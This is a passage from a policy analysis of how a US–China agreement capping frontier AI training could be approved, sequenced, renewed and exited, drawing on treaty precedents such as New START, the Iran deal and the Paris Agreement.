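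The assumption that Senate approval cuts the risk from 50% to 15% may also be too optimistic. According to *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*, 73% of Republicans supported leaving the INF Treaty and 74% of Democrats opposed leaving, although the Senate had approved the treaty by 93 to 5. The same article reports a similar split over the Iran nuclear deal, which had no Senate approval. Galbraith (2018) observed that presidents had rarely left major agreements, but this restraint has since weakened.

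### Reversible steps first

An interim deal works best if each side can stop as soon as the other does. In November 2013 Iran and six powers, including the United States, agreed on a six-month Joint Plan of Action. Iran froze or scaled back parts of its nuclear programme in return for some sanctions relief, including the release of frozen funds in instalments. Negotiators renewed the plan several times while they worked on the full deal of July 2015. The full deal went further than the interim plan, but on the US side it was still only a president's commitment and never received firmer approval.

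Scher and colleagues sketch a path for AI that also moves from light duties to heavy ones. They call it a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it. Their stages fit the American approval routes fairly well, although the matching in the last column is not theirs:

| Stage | What the two countries would do | US approval that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a leaders' declaration, including no first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | President alone |
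| 2 | Give notice of major training runs and exchange yearly confidential reports on high-consequence systems | President alone, with existing reporting powers or companies' consent |
| 3 | Test ways to verify how companies use their chips, and negotiate the cap | President alone for voluntary trials; a statute for compulsory ones |
| 4 | Put the cap and chip monitoring into force | Senate treaty plus a statute, or an act of Congress |

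The early stages would also give legislators evidence. Senators asked to approve inspections in stage four would know whether the trials in stage three had leaked trade secrets or missed hidden training runs. A successful trial might therefore raise the chance of approval. In the model, each ten-percentage-point increase in that chance adds about 0.1 years to the expected life of the combined route.

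The danger is that the two countries stop at stage two. A notification system is easy to set up and easy to praise, and a government that has one may feel less pressure to accept a cap. The September dialogue and incident channel could have this effect.

### Deadlines for approval

An interim agreement could state that it will lapse unless each party's legislature approves it within, say, twelve months. The deadline would reassure China that the United States could not benefit from the deal indefinitely without making a firm commitment. It would also give the president an argument for persuading reluctant senators.

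But if approval is unlikely, a strict deadline reduces the deal's expected time in force. In the last row of the sensitivity table, which roughly describes this case, a failed vote ends the deal after a year and the expected time in force falls to 2.33 years. The probability of approval would have to exceed about 72% for the strict deadline to do better than leaving the president's commitment alone. The deadline would also let opponents in the Senate end the whole arrangement just by delaying. An international text can't oblige the Senate to vote, so the president would need Congress to set its own timetable through a fast-track statute.

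In a softer version, if twelve months passed without approval, both countries would keep exchanging notices of training runs, but neither would have to start giving up chips. The parties could also allow one six-month extension if a vote was already scheduled. These terms would keep some pressure to approve the agreement without making its survival depend on the Senate's schedule.

The parties should have matching approval deadlines, or the fastest government will bear the burdens of the agreement alone. Twelve months would have been enough for New START in the Senate and for China's recent ratifications, but not for the EU's approval of the Council of Europe's AI convention, which took 20 months. The EU could cover part of the gap by applying the agreement provisionally. The other governments could approve it at different times and then deposit their documents together, as Obama and Xi did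 in Hangzhou.

Each additional approval adds a risk. If the chances of approval were 40% in the United States, 90% in China and 80% in the EU, and each decision were independent, all three would approve only 29% of the time. But the decisions would influence one another. China's leaders might well wait for the Senate, as they seem to have done with the test-ban treaty. A clause that let the agreement take effect among the parties that had approved it would keep the slowest party from blocking the others, but the clause would be useless if either the United States or China had not approved the agreement.

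### Votes before signature, and laws that outlast the agreement

Congress can also authorise agreements in advance. The 1954 food aid law authorised the short-term agreements with Taiwan and other countries that Koremenos describes, so presidents could change the goods and quantities every few years without returning to Congress. A statute on AI could similarly authorise a series of two-year caps, each adjusted to the latest models.

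If Congress authorised the agreement in advance, any failed vote would come before China had given anything up. The agreement would probably be more durable than a president's promise but less durable than one that Congress had approved after seeing the text. If the new president had a 35% chance of dropping it, an agreement signed at 0.1 years would be in force for 3.89 years on average, about the same as under the combined route. If signing had to wait until 0.6 years for the statute, the average would fall to 3.39 years. Congress would therefore need to pass the statute during the negotiations.

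A domestic law that does not depend on the agreement offers another kind of protection. For example, the 2020 statute that phases down HFC refrigerants in the United States would remain in force if the country left the Kigali Amendment. Suppose that by 2029 Congress had passed a similar law capping AI training, and that this law had an 80% chance of surviving a decision to leave the agreement. A new president with a 50% chance of leaving the agreement would then have only a 10% chance of ending the domestic cap. On average, American companies would observe the cap for 4.61 years, although the agreement would still last 3.45 years.

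That would slow a race after a collapse, provided the law lapsed if China withdrew or seriously broke the agreement. China would have to adopt an equivalent law. Its State Council could change a regulation far more quickly than Congress could repeal a statute, so a law passed by the NPCSC would be a somewhat better match.

### Expiry and renewal

A fixed term can make a promise more believable, as Koremenos argues from the coffee agreements. The United States and China already use short terms for trade. At their September summit, Trump and Xi extended a trade truce by two months, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Extensions this short keep both sides bargaining, but they are too short for a company to plan a data centre around or for a government to dismantle a factory.

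New START shows how a renewal clause can avoid a second round of approval. The treaty allowed an extension of up to five years, and Joe Biden extended it in February 2021 without a new Senate vote, two days before it would have expired. Russia's parliament did vote, and approved the extension within a day. The treaty could not be extended again and expired in February 2026.

The expiry date had also fallen 16 days after Biden's inauguration. A new president less interested in the treaty could have ended it by doing nothing. An AI agreement that entered into force in January 2027 with a five-year term would expire in January 2032, a year before the next inauguration. That would be a better date, because the president deciding whether to extend it would already have three years' experience of the agreement.

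Expiry is a serious drawback for an AI agreement because developers who expected the cap to end could spend its last year buying chips, collecting data and preparing a very large training run. The parties could reduce this risk by keeping chip monitoring in place for a year after expiry, or by making the cap continue automatically while they negotiated. Automatic continuation would favour the side that preferred the existing terms, so the other side would probably ask for a limit on it.

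Scher and colleagues chose unlimited duration for their agreement, with a review conference every three years. It would continue unless a party left, whereas a fixed-term agreement would end unless the parties renewed it. This default matters most when governments are distracted or divided, as the US government often is after elections.

### Finke's exit conditions

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, published in July, Finke (2026) gives the fullest account of how an AI cap should end. Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to limit training compute, that some countries outside the agreement could still develop frontier AI, and that the parties cannot remotely shut down one another's chips.

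Finke looked at earlier agreements, including START, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none defines conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out what happens when one country wants to leave early. An AI agreement needs to define those conditions, because its supporters generally want the limits to loosen once developers can build stronger systems safely.

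Finke compares possible conditions for raising the limit by how accurately they track the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much national sovereignty they preserve and whether they have worked before. A fixed date is easy to verify but is a poor guide to whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a much more accurate guide, but experts disagree about how to measure it. The parties could also raise the limit if there had been no AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one deliberately, and larger models might be dangerous even if smaller ones had a good record.

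Because nobody can yet write a satisfactory test, Finke recommends postponing it:

1. The limit applies for five years, and the parties set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing it.
2. The conditions must cover AI systems escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
3. If the parties have not agreed on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.
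4. A country may leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

Finke's four-month notice period assumes that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. The parties would need to be released from the agreement in time to stay ahead of that country, and developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as about four months. Most of the 86 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010) require longer notice, with four months ranking at the 28th percentile.

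This calculation protects a country that leaves for a good reason, but it does little to protect the countries that remain. The United States and China already have large data centres. Either could give notice, spend four months preparing its code and data, and begin a very large training run on the day its obligations ended. A partner that had given up some of its chips would need more than four months to recover, since the fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 12 months to build.

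Scher and colleagues were more worried about the country that leaves, so their draft would require it to give 12 months' notice and to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. They also suggest stronger measures, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's monitored chips. A president could hardly promise these measures without Congress, and they would probably be among the hardest provisions to get through the Senate.

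Finke accepts that large-scale monitoring of computing power might give the parties better warning of an outside rival, so that they could accept a longer notice period. If no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a party could then normally leave only with the consent of all the parties, or if it could show that the parties had meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances might also allow a party to leave.

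The evidence for omitting the withdrawal clause is thin. Finke cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and armament of warships. But that treaty allowed any party to end it with two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. Senators would also be reluctant to approve an arms agreement with no exit, especially if they feared that China might cheat.

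### Whether leaving should be easy

Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* compares an exit clause to insurance. A government that can leave if the agreement turns out badly is more willing to join, and may accept stricter limits than it would in a permanent deal. A senator who doubted the cap might vote for it if the United States could leave after a Chinese violation.

Easy exit could also make revision easier, because a party that can credibly threaten to leave can demand better terms. The agreement would need frequent revision. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals under which governments would reconsider their compute thresholds every year or every couple of months. A government that had to follow an outdated threshold for a year after giving notice of withdrawal might prefer to break the agreement.

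Helfer points out that the same freedom means governments may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, and that partners who expect this will invest less in the agreement. With AI, the benefits of leaving could be unusually large and hard to reverse. A country can reverse a tariff increase, but its rivals cannot take away what it has learned about building a more capable model. North Korea received nuclear assistance as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

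Research on environmental agreements gives only limited support to the idea that easy exit attracts members. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) covers 619 agreements. Between 2004 and 2014, countries were less likely to sign agreements that required less than 12 months' withdrawal notice than those that required exactly 12. Notice periods above 12 months multiplied the odds of signing by more than ten, but only about 2% of the agreements had one, and in the previous decade such periods lowered the odds.

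The same study found a clearer benefit from flexibility inside an agreement, such as exceptions, reservations and procedures for changing the text. Each step up on a four-point scale of this flexibility roughly doubled the odds of signing. Governments therefore seem to value being able to adjust an agreement, and the parties can allow that without making withdrawal quick. Governments were also more likely to sign when they had accepted the same withdrawal notice period before. The most common periods are six and 12 months, according to Helfer, so governments might accept 12 months more readily than four.

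Koremenos and Nau found that agreements tend to have longer notice periods where members could gain by cheating while others complied. They also found that agreements more often bar withdrawal for an initial period where a government might be tempted to abandon its own promise later. An AI cap has both problems, so its negotiators might want both a long notice period and an initial bar like the one in the Paris Agreement.

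Leaving a treaty also has consequences beyond the terms of its exit clause. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, found that withdrawal harms later cooperation, including on security, and that the harm spreads further into other subjects when the withdrawal has larger material consequences. Helfer found that countries had left only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004.

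An agreement with many members can often survive one of them leaving. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that a single exit need not cause alarm, but that several close together can make an organisation end sooner. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, considers such a run of exits unlikely after American withdrawals because public support in other countries remains largely intact. An AI cap would be much more vulnerable to a run of exits than the Paris Agreement has been.

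On balance, the notice period for withdrawal should grow with the commitment. Thirty days would be enough for an interim deal that only covers exchanging information, since either side could stop without losing much. Once legislatures had approved a cap and the parties had begun giving up chips, 12 months would be safer, with inspectors staying in the data centres until the last day. During that time, the parties could still change the thresholds quickly and suspend particular duties if inspectors found a serious violation.
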